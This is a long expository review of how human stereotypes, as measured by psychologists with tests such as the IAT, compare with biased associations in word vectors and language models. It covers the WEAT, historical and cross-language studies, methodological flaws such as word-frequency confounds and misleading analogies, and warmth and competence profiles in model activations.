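# Human stereotypes and harmful associations inside large language models: what the comparison supports

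## Stereotypes, how psychologists measure them, and what is inside a language model

A stereotype is a generalised belief that members of a social group have some characteristic. Psychologists have studied stereotypes since the 1930s, at first by asking people which traits went with which groups and later also by timing how fast people sort words. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text that people wrote. Over the past decade, computer scientists have found links between groups and traits in these models and in simpler language systems. Many of these links resemble the ones psychologists had already measured in people, but it is much less clear how far the resemblance goes.

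People's association of men with career and women with family shows up in how fast they sort words. Salles, Awad and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias Among Health Care Professionals and Surgeons*, analysed records from a word-sorting test on the website Project Implicit. On average, test-takers sorted words faster when "male" shared a key with "career" and "female" with "family" than when the pairings were reversed. This average difference appeared among 910,887 people outside health care and was slightly larger among 42,991 people who worked in it.

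In a body of text, the link shows up in which words appear together. *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews* (2024) trained word vectors on text from practice interviews for the Indian civil service. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word and is learned from the contexts in which the word appears, so words with similar contexts have similar lists. In these vectors, "he", "man" and "male" were more closely associated with words such as "salary", "office" and "corporation", while "she", "woman" and "female" were more closely associated with "home", "marriage" and "cousins".

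One can look for the link in what a language model writes. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) used lists of professional words ("corporate", "office", "promote") and personal ones ("home", "wedding", "daughter") to examine reference letters written by language models. The title illustrates the contrast at issue, in which the woman is credited with warmth and the man with standing.

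The two computer studies use nearly the same career and family words. Both draw on a word-vector test that, according to *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019), Caliskan and colleagues modeled on the psychologists' sorting test. Because such studies share materials, their agreement is a little weaker as evidence than it looks. The choice of words can also change the result. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) first repeated the comparison with the male and female names from earlier work and found the expected split between work and family. With a much larger set of names from an online baby-name list, it found only minor differences.

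### Stereotype, prejudice and discrimination

Psychologists distinguish what people believe about a group, what they feel towards it and how they treat its members. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues, 2025) uses definitions from social psychology, in which a stereotype is a bias in cognition, prejudice a bias in attitude and discrimination a bias in behaviour. The three often occur together but can occur separately. A manager may believe that mothers put family before work, yet feel only goodwill towards them and promote them. Another may have no particular belief about mothers but still pass them over because the company's rules penalise part-time work.

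A stereotype can be neutral or even flattering. Davani and colleagues point out that the compliment "women are polite" belongs to a long history of expecting politeness and servitude from women, and that it could harm them if it influenced which jobs a system recommended to them.

Some frequent pairings of a group with a characteristic are facts rather than stereotypes. Texts about the French kings of the 1600s, for example, will pair them with being white. Davani and colleagues argue that a full description of a stereotype has to name the target group, the attribute, the relation between them, who holds the belief and in what setting. Anti-Black stereotypes that are common in the United States, for example, are not as common in South Asia. Most tests of language systems specify only the group and the attribute.

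*Association* is a more modest word for what such tests find. It means a measurable tendency for one concept to bring up or favour another, whether or not anyone endorses the link. The result from the Indian interviews is an association. Calling it a stereotype means also claiming that some group of people holds the corresponding belief about women and men, which the vectors alone cannot establish.

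### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

Most adults can recite stereotypes that they think are false. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, distinguished knowing a cultural stereotype from believing it, which in her usage means accepting it as true. She argued that an influential line of theory in the psychology of prejudice confused the two. That theory held that everyone learns the stereotypes of their society, that people apply them automatically, and that prejudice is therefore inevitable.

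Her first study tested whether prejudiced and unprejudiced people differ in what they know. Devine asked 40 white psychology students to list anonymously what the cultural stereotype of Black people contains, regardless of their own beliefs. The students then completed a seven-item questionnaire on racial attitudes, and she split them at the median into 21 higher in prejudice and 19 lower. The two groups wrote similar lists. "Poor" appeared in 80% of the high-prejudice group's lists and 75% of the low-prejudice group's, and "aggressive" appeared in 60% of both. None of the differences was statistically significant, and two judges who read the lists could not reliably tell which group a writer came from.

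The small sample limits what we can conclude from the null result. "Athletic" appeared in 75% of the high-prejudice lists and 50% of the low-prejudice ones, but with about twenty people in each group, even a gap that large is not statistically significant. The study makes a large difference in knowledge unlikely, but it cannot show that the two groups' knowledge is equal.

Devine uses the difference between automatic and controlled processes to explain how unprejudiced people come to act on their beliefs. Automatic processes start without intention when a cue appears, while controlled ones need attention and time. In an earlier experiment that Devine describes, Neely told participants to expect the name of a bird after the word "body". When the second word came a quarter of a second later, "body" still sped up recognition of words like "arm", despite this expectation. When it came two seconds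 later, the expectation had taken effect, and participants recognized bird names faster and body parts more slowly. Devine proposed that encountering a member of a group likewise activates the stereotype in everyone, and that people low in prejudice then inhibit it and replace it with their own beliefs.

Her second and third studies supported this account. When participants could not consciously monitor the stereotype's activation, those high and low in prejudice alike judged ambiguous behaviour in line with it. When participants deliberately wrote down their thoughts, only those low in prejudice replaced stereotypical thoughts with egalitarian ones. Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticised Devine's experimental evidence for the automatic half of the model on several grounds and designed a different method to avoid the problems.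 The distinction between knowing a stereotype and endorsing it does not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

A language model trained on human writing will pick up what people say about groups, including stereotypes they mention only to reject. Finding a stereotype in a model is therefore evidence of something like knowledge, and a researcher would need a further argument to show anything like endorsement.

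### Explicit and indirect tests

In an explicit test, researchers ask people directly for their opinion about a group. On the Project Implicit website, for instance, visitors rate on a seven-point scale how strongly they associate career with males or females, and then do the same for family. But people may not want to answer honestly, or may not have an answer ready. In an indirect test, researchers infer an association from performance on another task.

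The best-known indirect test is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced it with a thought experiment. Suppose a person has to say "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names. Mixing faces and names in one series is no harder than doing them separately. If the rule is then reversed for names only, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names, each rule is still easy by itself, but the mixed series becomes slow and full of mistakes because the person already connects male names with male faces. The slowdown measures how strong that connection is.

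The original procedure replaced the spoken words with two computer keys and had five steps. Researchers later split each of the two mixed tasks into a shorter and a longer block, which makes seven. In the career and family version the blocks run like this:

| Block | Left key | Right key | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | male names | female names | practice |
| 2 | career words | family words | practice |
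| 3 | male names, career words | female names, family words | stereotypical pairing, short block |
| 4 | male names, career words | female names, family words | stereotypical pairing, long block |
| 5 | female names | male names | practice with the sides switched |
| 6 | female names, career words | male names, family words | counter-stereotypical pairing, short block |
| 7 | female names, career words | male names, family words | counter-stereotypical pairing, long block |

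The participant sorts names and words by pressing a left or right key, and never gives an opinion about women or men. In block 1 names such as "Paul" or "Emily" appear one at a time. Block 2 does the same with words like "salary" and "children". In blocks 3 and 4 names and words alternate, and "Paul" and "salary" both need the left key. In block 5 the participant practices sorting the names with the keys swapped. Blocks 6 and 7 mix names and words again, but now "Emily" shares the left key with "salary", and "Paul" shares the right key with "children".

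Lane, Banaji and colleagues (2007), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend 20 trials for each short mixed block and 40 for each long one. They also recommend that half the participants start with the counter-stereotypical pairing, because whichever pairing comes first tends to interfere with the other. The first of the 1998 experiments shows how large this effect can be. In it, 32 students sorted flowers and insects, or musical instruments and weapons, together with pleasant and unpleasant words. They were slower when insects or weapons shared a key with pleasant words, by an average of 129 milliseconds if they had started with that pairing and 223 milliseconds if they had started with the easier one.

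The same students rated the four categories on questionnaires. Their ratings correlated only weakly with their IAT results, about .19 on average. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz took this as a sign that the two methods measure different things, but noted that the correlation might also be weak because nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects, which left little variation to correlate. In their third experiment, on race, white students who described themselves as unprejudiced were still faster when white-sounding names, rather than Black-sounding ones, shared a key with pleasant words.

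Results like that one gave the word "implicit" its popular meaning of "unconscious". Many specialists now think that meaning is too strong. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend using "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured", because researchers can easily agree on whether a measure is indirect but have much more trouble agreeing on whether the underlying process is automatic. Others would keep "implicit" as a synonym for "automatic". Here, *implicit bias* in people means the automatic association that indirect tests are meant to measure. For a language model, the phrase can only refer to a test result, since no unconscious state accompanies that result. Psychologists also dispute how reliable the IAT is and how well its scores predict behaviour.

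### The D score

A raw difference in milliseconds favours slow people, who tend to show larger gaps simply because all their times are longer and more variable. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the spread of the person's own response times. In its simple form, which *Does National Context Matter When Women Surpass Their Partner in Status?* used to compare nine countries, the score is

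D = (mean time in the counter-stereotypical blocks − mean time in the stereotypical blocks) / standard deviation of all trials in those blocks.

Suppose someone takes an average of 850 milliseconds to respond when "female" shares a key with "career", and 700 when "male" does, and the standard deviation of all these trials is 250. Dividing the 150-millisecond difference by 250 gives a D of 0.6. A slower person with averages of 1,700 and 1,400 and a standard deviation of 500 would also get 0.6. On the verbal scale in *Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course*, scores between 0.35 and 0.65 count as a moderate preference. A score of zero means equal speed in both pairings, and a negative score means the person was faster with the counter-stereotypical pairing.

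In the standard scoring procedure, as Lane and colleagues describe it, researchers first delete trials longer than ten seconds and drop anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds. They then compute one ratio for the two short blocks and another for the two long ones, each with its own standard deviation, and average the two ratios. If the figures above came from the long blocks, and the short blocks gave a difference of 160 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 320, the ratios would be 0.6 and 0.5 and the final D would be 0.55.

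The score runs from −2 to 2. It has a limit because the gap between the two pairings is divided by a standard deviation that covers both pairings together, so a larger gap also increases the standard deviation. In the extreme case, every trial in one pairing takes the same long time and every trial in the other takes the same short time. The standard deviation is then exactly half the gap, and D is 2.

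Among the people outside health care in the data of Salles and colleagues, the mean D for career and family was 0.37. Among the health workers it was 0.44 for women and 0.31 for men, although women and men gave practically identical answers to the explicit questions. It is hard to read the higher score among women as hostility towards women. A more natural reading, in Devine's terms, is that the score partly reflects familiarity with a cultural pattern. (People choose to visit the website, so none of these averages describes a whole population.)

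Explicit and indirect measures can also show the same average stereotype across a group while only weakly predicting each other for individuals. In an earlier set of 83,084 career and family tests from the web, Lane and colleagues report strong average effects on both measures, but a correlation of only .16 between them. What people say about gender and career thus accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how they sort the words.

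The D score is relative, which matters for every attempt to copy the test for machines. A value of 0.6 may come from a strong link between women and family, a strong link between men and career, or some of each, and Lane and colleagues advise against trying to separate the parts.

### The content of stereotypes

Many beliefs about groups are mixed rather than purely negative. Neither "career" nor "family", for example, is an insult. Earlier social psychologists had mostly looked for prejudice only in unflattering stereotypes. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, proposed instead that stereotypes vary along two dimensions, *warmth* (perceived good intent) and *competence* (perceived ability). They reasoned that people meeting a stranger or another group want to know whether the others mean well and whether they can act on their intentions.

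People tend to see high-status groups as competent, and groups that compete with their own as cold. High or low competence and high or low warmth give four combinations, each with its own typical emotion. The examples, which Fiske and colleagues give from American society, describe how people perceive these groups.

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Pity: elderly people, disabled people, housewives | Admiration: one's own group, close allies, the middle class |
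| **Low warmth** | Contempt: welfare recipients | Envy: rich people, Asians, Jews, career women |

Participants in nine samples rated a range of groups, and they rated many of them high on either warmth or competence and low on the other. They tended to see higher-status groups as more competent and competing groups as less warm. On this account, the flattering half of a mixed stereotype helps maintain the group's social position. People can praise housewives as warm while believing they are not fit for much outside the home, or respect a successful minority's abilities while resenting the group.

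The table also complicates the opening example, because it places housewives and career women in opposite corners. A test that links "female" with "family" detects one stereotype of women but misses the penalty for women who do not fit it, whom people see as capable but cold. A researcher who looked only for negative words about women would miss most of both stereotypes.

Fiske and colleagues wanted to measure shared cultural stereotypes, meaning how society views a group. In Devine's terms, their model describes the stereotypes people know, and only indirectly the ones they believe. Davani and colleagues list later work, including a version that divides warmth into morality and sociability, a rival model that adds a dimension from traditional to progressive beliefs, and studies that find further themes such as health and appearance. The two original dimensions, warmth and competence, are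 a useful minimum for comparing people with language models, but they do not cover everything a stereotype may contain.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece, called a *token*. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. A chatbot writes an answer by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

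A model given the words "After the baby came, my sister went back to" will assign probabilities to "work", "bed", "school" and other possible next words. Replacing "sister" with "brother" will change those probabilities. If the probability of "work" rises, the model has an association between men and work in the sense defined above, and the researcher has found it without asking the model about men and work directly.

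Between input and output, the program works only with numbers. It first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. This *word vector*, or embedding, is the same in every sentence, so "nurse" starts with the same numbers in "my uncle is a nurse" as in "my aunt is a nurse". The vectors then go through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates the numbers at each position in the text, drawing on the earlier positions. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes at a given layer while processing a given text. After a few layers, the activations at "nurse" will differ between the two sentences because information about the uncle or the aunt has reached that position.

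Modern language models are harder to study than the older word vectors. Each word had a single vector, so a researcher could measure how far "woman" lay from "family". In a modern model, a word's activations depend on the text, the position and the layer, so a researcher has to specify all three. The response times used in the IAT also have no obvious counterpart, so researchers who adapt the test must measure something else, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether or not the pairing is stereotypical.

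The calculations in each layer depend on a large set of stored numbers, the weights, which training adjusts in two phases. In the first, *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token in a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program changes the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. This procedure does not separate facts from prejudices. If the texts mention children more often after women's names than after men's, a model that does the same will make better predictions.

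After pretraining, developers use *alignment training* to teach the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, typically with examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers. A chatbot that declines to rank men and women by their devotion to family has usually learned to do so in this phase. Researchers can't tell from the refusal whether the association from pretraining is still present in the activations, so they have to check that separately.

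### Three meanings of "map onto"

People who write that human stereotypes "map onto" the associations in a model, or that models "mirror" or "inherit" human bias, may mean that the content, the process or the consequences are similar. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and none follows from the others.

A claim about content is that the model links groups with the same attributes as people do, such as women with family, and older people with warmth and a lack of competence. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's associations with human ratings or IAT scores. It is the easiest of the claims to support and in some ways the weakest, because a good encyclopaedia article describing stereotypes would also match the human data, and nobody would conclude that the article has a bias like a person's.

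A claim about process is that the associations work similarly in people and models. In Devine's account, encountering a member of a group activates the stereotype unintentionally, and people who reject the stereotype must then make an effort to suppress it. To show something comparable in a model, researchers would have to find that mentioning a group changes the model's activations in a particular way, and that this change alters its answer to a question about a member of that group. Similar answers are not enough to show this, because two systems can give the same biased answer for different reasons.

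A claim about consequences is that the associations in a model lead to the same kinds of harm as human stereotypes. The two main kinds are *representational harm*, which comes from how a group is portrayed, and *allocational harm*, which comes from giving a group fewer opportunities or resources. Neither requires a human-like mechanism. A program that sorts job applications and marks people down for gaps in employment could deny many mothers an interview even if it had no information about gender.

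The same piece of text can do both kinds of harm. Suppose a model writes letters for two equally qualified applicants, and praises the woman for her kindness and the man for his results. If letters like these are common, the portrayal does representational harm even if the woman gets the job. If the employer hires the man because the letters made him seem the stronger candidate, the harm is also allocational.

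## How stereotypes in text become distances between word vectors

The step from text to word vectors is the best understood part of the route from human stereotypes to model output, because the procedure is fairly simple. The classic results come from word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), now outdated programs that gave each word one fixed vector. These results still matter because much of the later work on language models borrowed its methods and word lists from them.

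### Learning words from their neighbours

Programs can learn word vectors from text alone. GloVe starts by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together, for example within ten words of each other, and puts the counts in a table with one row per word. It then searches for a vector for each word that is much shorter than its row, typically about 300 numbers, so that the table can be approximately reconstructed from the vectors.

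Word2vec learns by predicting neighbouring words, but the result is similar. As Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, explain, Levy and Goldberg had proved that one common version of word2vec implicitly compresses a table too. Apart from a constant, each entry in that table is the *pointwise mutual information* of two words:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

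Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. The entry is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often.

A short vector cannot hold every detail of a row, so words with similar rows end up with similar vectors, even if the words never occur together. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne", whose vectors are close because both words appear in contexts typical of cities.

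A stereotype can enter the vectors in the same way. Suppose no writer in a collection of text says that nursing is women's work, but sentences like "the nurse finished her shift" are more common than versions with "his". The row for "nurse" then has high entries under "she" and "her", as do the rows for "sister" and "waitress". The program therefore gives these words somewhat similar vectors, even if none of the writers believed the stereotype.

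Counts of neighbouring words also don't record what a sentence claims. "A woman's place is in the home" and "a woman's place is not in the home" each add one to the number of times "woman" appears near "home".

Compression can also make an association stronger than it was in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender lean of words in Wikipedia with their lean in word2vec vectors trained on it, using a scale on which negative numbers mean female. "Nurse" went from −0.19 in the text to −1.05 in the vectors, and "housekeeper" from −0.13 to −0.93. The average lean, ignoring direction, rose from 0.25 to 0.45 for 68 gender-stereotyped words but stayed at about 0.12 for 200 randomly chosen words. The researchers argue that "nurse" moves towards the female words because it occurs with them and also shares other neighbouring words with them. The sizes of these changes depend on two estimated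 constants, but those estimates do not as easily explain why the average rose for stereotyped words and not for random ones.

### Cosine similarity and the WEAT

The usual measure of closeness between two word vectors is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, the sum we get by multiplying the vectors' first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

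Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used this measure in place of the IAT's response times. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, needs four lists of words. Two contain *target* words, such as male names (X) and female names (Y). The other two contain *attribute* words, such as career words (A) and family words (B). Each target word w gets a score:

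s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

A positive score means that the word lies closer to career than to family. The effect size compares the two groups of names:

d = (mean s in X − mean s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

A simplified example with two-dimensional vectors shows the arithmetic. Let "salary" be (1, 0) and "home" be (0, 1), and let each be the only word in its list. The vector for "Paul" is (4, 3) and has length 5. Its dot product with "salary" is 4, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8.

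| Name | Vector | Cosine with "salary" | Cosine with "home" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Paul | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Lisa | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Amy | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The male names have a mean score of 0.44 and the female names −0.10. Dividing the difference, 0.54, by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.327, gives a d of 1.65.

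The maximum value of d is 2, so this looks like a very strong association, even though Lisa does not lean either way and Amy leans only slightly. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave d unchanged, because d measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate, and they can separate cleanly even when every word leans only a tiny amount. Like the D score of the IAT, d is also relative.

A *permutation test* checks whether chance could produce such a separation. It divides the names into two equal groups in every possible way, regardless of gender, and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger difference than the real one. Four names allow six divisions, and here the real one gives the largest difference. But that would happen one time in six by luck alone, so four names can never give a convincing result. Eight names on each side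 allow 12,870 divisions, so the real one is much less likely to come first by luck.

### Ten associations from psychology

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded vectors that GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion words of web text, and they took their word lists from existing studies. Eight of their ten tests repeated an IAT. The other two used first names from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the name. Applicants with names typical of white Americans were 50% more likely to get an interview. Caliskan and colleagues tested whether those names also lay closer to pleasant words.

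The table gives the effect sizes for people and for two sets of vectors. Word2vec produced the second set from about 100 billion words of Google News.

| Association | People (IAT) | GloVe, web | word2vec, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
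| The same with names from the résumé experiment | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same with résumé names and a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male names career, female names family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics male, arts female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science male, arts female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
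| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All ten GloVe results were statistically significant and in the expected direction. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the human and WEAT figures in each row directly, so the careers row does not show that web text is more than twice as biased as people are. The human figure is based on response times and depends on how much they vary, while the WEAT figure depends on how much the words on the lists differ from each other. The vectors resemble an average over everyone who wrote the text, so they don't show how much the writers differ.

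The news vectors gave a weaker result for race and none for age. Caliskan and colleagues point out that many of the names were rare in the smaller collection, which makes their vectors noisy. They had also chosen tests of widespread attitudes for which word lists were available, so we cannot infer from ten successes out of ten how the method would do on an arbitrary stereotype. Even so, the agreement was striking for a program that had learned only from text. A draft from the previous year, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), was titled *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a stronger claim than that of the published version, which dropped "necessarily" from the title.

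The same vectors contained accurate information about society. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly each occupation's name was associated with women rather than men, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its workers in the United States who were women in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women was 0.84. A short distance between "nurse" and "woman" can therefore reflect a stereotype, a fact about employment or both, and the distance alone is not enough to tell which.

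### A century of English and 25 languages

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, tried to separate the stereotype from the fact. They had official figures on the share of women in each occupation, as well as ratings from online workers of how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. Both predicted the gender lean of occupations in the Google News vectors. When Garg and colleagues entered the two into one regression, the ratings still predicted the lean and the employment figures no longer did. This suggests that the vectors follow what people think about jobs more closely than who does them. (The raters were Americans on a crowdwork site, and may not represent the country.)

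Garg and colleagues also used separate vectors for each decade of the twentieth century, trained on American English books and other historical texts. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, the gender lean of occupations tracked the share of women in them. On average the occupations leaned male, but the lean shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered them. The adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990. The adjectives associated with women changed most in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement.

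Garg and colleagues represented each ethnic group by its surnames, and the occupation closest to white surnames was "smith". Smith is also a common surname, so they had to leave the word out of their regressions.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, compared languages instead of decades. They used career and family IAT results from 657,335 people in 39 countries, and assumed that most participants spoke the dominant language of their country. For each language, they measured how strongly the vectors linked men with career and women with family. Speakers of languages with a stronger link tended to have higher IAT scores. The correlation was 0.50 for vectors trained on film and television subtitles and 0.48 for vectors trained on Wikipedia. These figures are imprecise because the study covered so few languages, and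 the 95% confidence interval for the subtitle correlation runs from 0.08 to 0.77.

People's answers to direct questions about gender and career did not reliably correlate with the vectors. The data are too limited to show that text carries implicit associations but leaves out explicit ones. For Wikipedia, the explicit correlation was 0.34, and its confidence interval overlaps heavily with that of the implicit correlation. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that a WEAT score mixes the two kinds of bias, which seems likely since people write both deliberate opinions and unconsidered phrases.

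Lewis and Lupyan tested a preregistered prediction on a second dataset, with more than 200,000 participants. They compared Americans and Britons on 31 IATs, and the group whose variety of English had the stronger link tended to show the stronger association. This is better evidence than the first correlation because it covers many topics and compares two countries that share a language.

### Flaws in the WEAT and in word analogies

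The word lists in a WEAT influence its result more than the early studies acknowledged. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed this with the words "door" and "curtain". "Door" scores as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman". The effect size is 2, the maximum, in both cases.

With one target word on each side, d always has its maximum size, 2 or −2, even when the two words' scores differ only in the third decimal place. The numerator of d is the difference between the two scores, and the denominator is their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the distance between them. With longer lists, d can be smaller, and Caliskan and colleagues used between 6 and 32 target words on each side. But d is still a poor measure of how strong an association is, as the toy example showed.

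The WEAT also assumes that the two lists of attribute words are about equally frequent, and longer lists do not correct a difference in frequency. The length of a word's vector depends on how often the word occurs, and the cosine divides by this length. A neutral word has the same dot product with "man" and "woman", but if one of the two is much more common, the division gives different cosines, and the neutral word seems more closely associated with one gender. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that pairs like "man" and "woman" occur about equally often in most text, so tests of gender usually avoid the largest errors of this kind. The errors may be larger in tests that use lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

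Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, showed how misleading frequency can be. They gathered 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Few areas had enough text to train good vectors alone, so they trained a shared word2vec model and then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the WEAT on each copy, using Black and white names with pleasant and unpleasant words. The scores had a correlation of 0.23 with both the average racial IAT score of the area's residents and how much more warmly residents said they felt towards white people than towards Black people. The correlation with the IAT barely changed after controls for poverty, education, population and region.

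Then van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets relative to white names. The WEAT's correlation with the IAT fell to 0.06, and the WEAT no longer had a statistically significant link with any outcome. They explain that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that word vectors tend to group words of similar frequency. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so their vectors end up closer to those of the rarer, more negative words.

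There was already a sign in the raw results that something was wrong. In areas with higher anti-Black scores on the WEAT, surveys found *less* racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action, and residential segregation was lower. The control explains the segregation result less well than the others, since the coefficient only shrank from −0.19 to −0.12, which is no longer significant but not close to zero. Still, anyone who had looked only at the two correlations with racial attitudes would have taken them as good validation of the test.

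Word analogies are the most famous evidence of bias in word vectors, but they turned out to be the weakest. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman" and finds the word whose vector is nearest the result, which is "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues drew wide attention to stereotyped completions with the title of their 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They also proposed a way to remove gender from the vectors, but it left much of the stereotyping recoverable.

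Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code for completing analogies cannot return any word in the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to …", it cannot return "doctor". When they removed this restriction, the standard method returned "doctor", and it returned "computer programmer" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …".

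These answers do not show that the vectors are free of bias either. Without the ban, the program mostly repeats a word from the question, whatever the question is. It also completes "man is to king" with "woman is to king", and its accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies drops from 74% to 21%. The analogy test is therefore poor evidence for or against bias.

Selective reporting made the problem worse. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the offensive analogies in successive versions of one paper and found that some of the reported answers were far down the list of candidates, one with an average rank of 7,172. The first version of the paper had accidentally used a question entered the wrong way round, and still reported an analogy that seemed to confirm the stereotype its researchers were looking for.

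The underlying finding holds up against these criticisms, though in a more modest form. The measure that Ethayarajh and colleagues designed to avoid the flaws of the WEAT still places "nurse" and "housekeeper" well on the female side, and Nissim and colleagues say that word vectors encode human biases. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) reduced the researcher's freedom to choose convenient words by generating the tests automatically from lists of names. Crowdworkers judged the resulting associations largely consistent with human stereotypes. The results for gender words now look reliable. The results for racial groups come from names that differ greatly in frequency, and I would not rely on the size of those associations without a control for frequency.

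### Vectors that change with context

Running the WEAT on a modern language model requires sentences as well as words, and researchers at first used very plain ones. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) put the WEAT's word lists into templates such as "T likes A" and used the model's probabilities instead of distances. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) kept the distances but measured them between the vectors that words receive inside sentences. They ran 92 association tests on models including BERT and GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan later drew the sentences at random from real text so the result would not depend on one template.

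All these methods need a new pair of attribute lists for each stereotype. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, instead measured language models on warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the stereotype content model. They took words that psychologists had classified as high or low in warmth ("friendliness", "insincere"), placed them in sentences without gendered words, and averaged the vectors of each group. Subtracting the low average from the high one gives a direction in the model's activations that runs from cold to warm. They found a direction for competence in the same way. Any other word's stereotype profile is its position along these two directions.

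To check the directions, Schuster and colleagues used them to classify further words as high or low in warmth and competence. Depending on the model, they were right 66% to 83% of the time for warmth and 67% to 84% for competence, except with a small model called GPT-Neo, which reached only 33% for competence until they moved the dividing line between high and low.

They then compared 100 female and 100 male first names in twelve models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.2, in sentences such as "This is Mary". Every model showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups. Female names leaned towards warmth in all twelve, and male names leaned towards competence in most. In GPT-Neo the female names leaned towards competence too, and in OLMo the difference in competence was not significant. The results were much weaker for nine pairs of words like "aunt" and "uncle", although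 the direction was usually the same.

The lean was fairly consistent from layer to layer, except that in some models it reversed in the first or last layer. A researcher who examined only the last layer could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model. The choice of sentences also mattered. For example, the directions worked much less well in GPT-2 with sentences from Reddit.

These profiles extend the older finding to the kind of system people use now, but the models were small and are no longer current, and some older problems remain. Schuster and colleagues standardised the positions of the names, so the profiles show that female names are warmer relative to male names, but not how warm either group is. They report no adjustment for how common each name is, so frequency could affect these results too. Warmth and competence may also be hard to separate in vectors. According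 to the review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Kurdi and colleagues found that groups more closely associated with warm words also tended to be more closely associated with competent ones, in both word vectors and IATs. The stereotype content model predicts no link or a negative one. Finally, an association in a model's activations does not necessarily predict what the model writes.

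### What the correlations show about cause

Lewis and Lupyan describe three ways a stereotype could end up in both people's minds and their language. People may hold the stereotype first and express it when they write. They may learn it from what they hear and read. Or something else, such as the actual division of work between women and men, may shape both.

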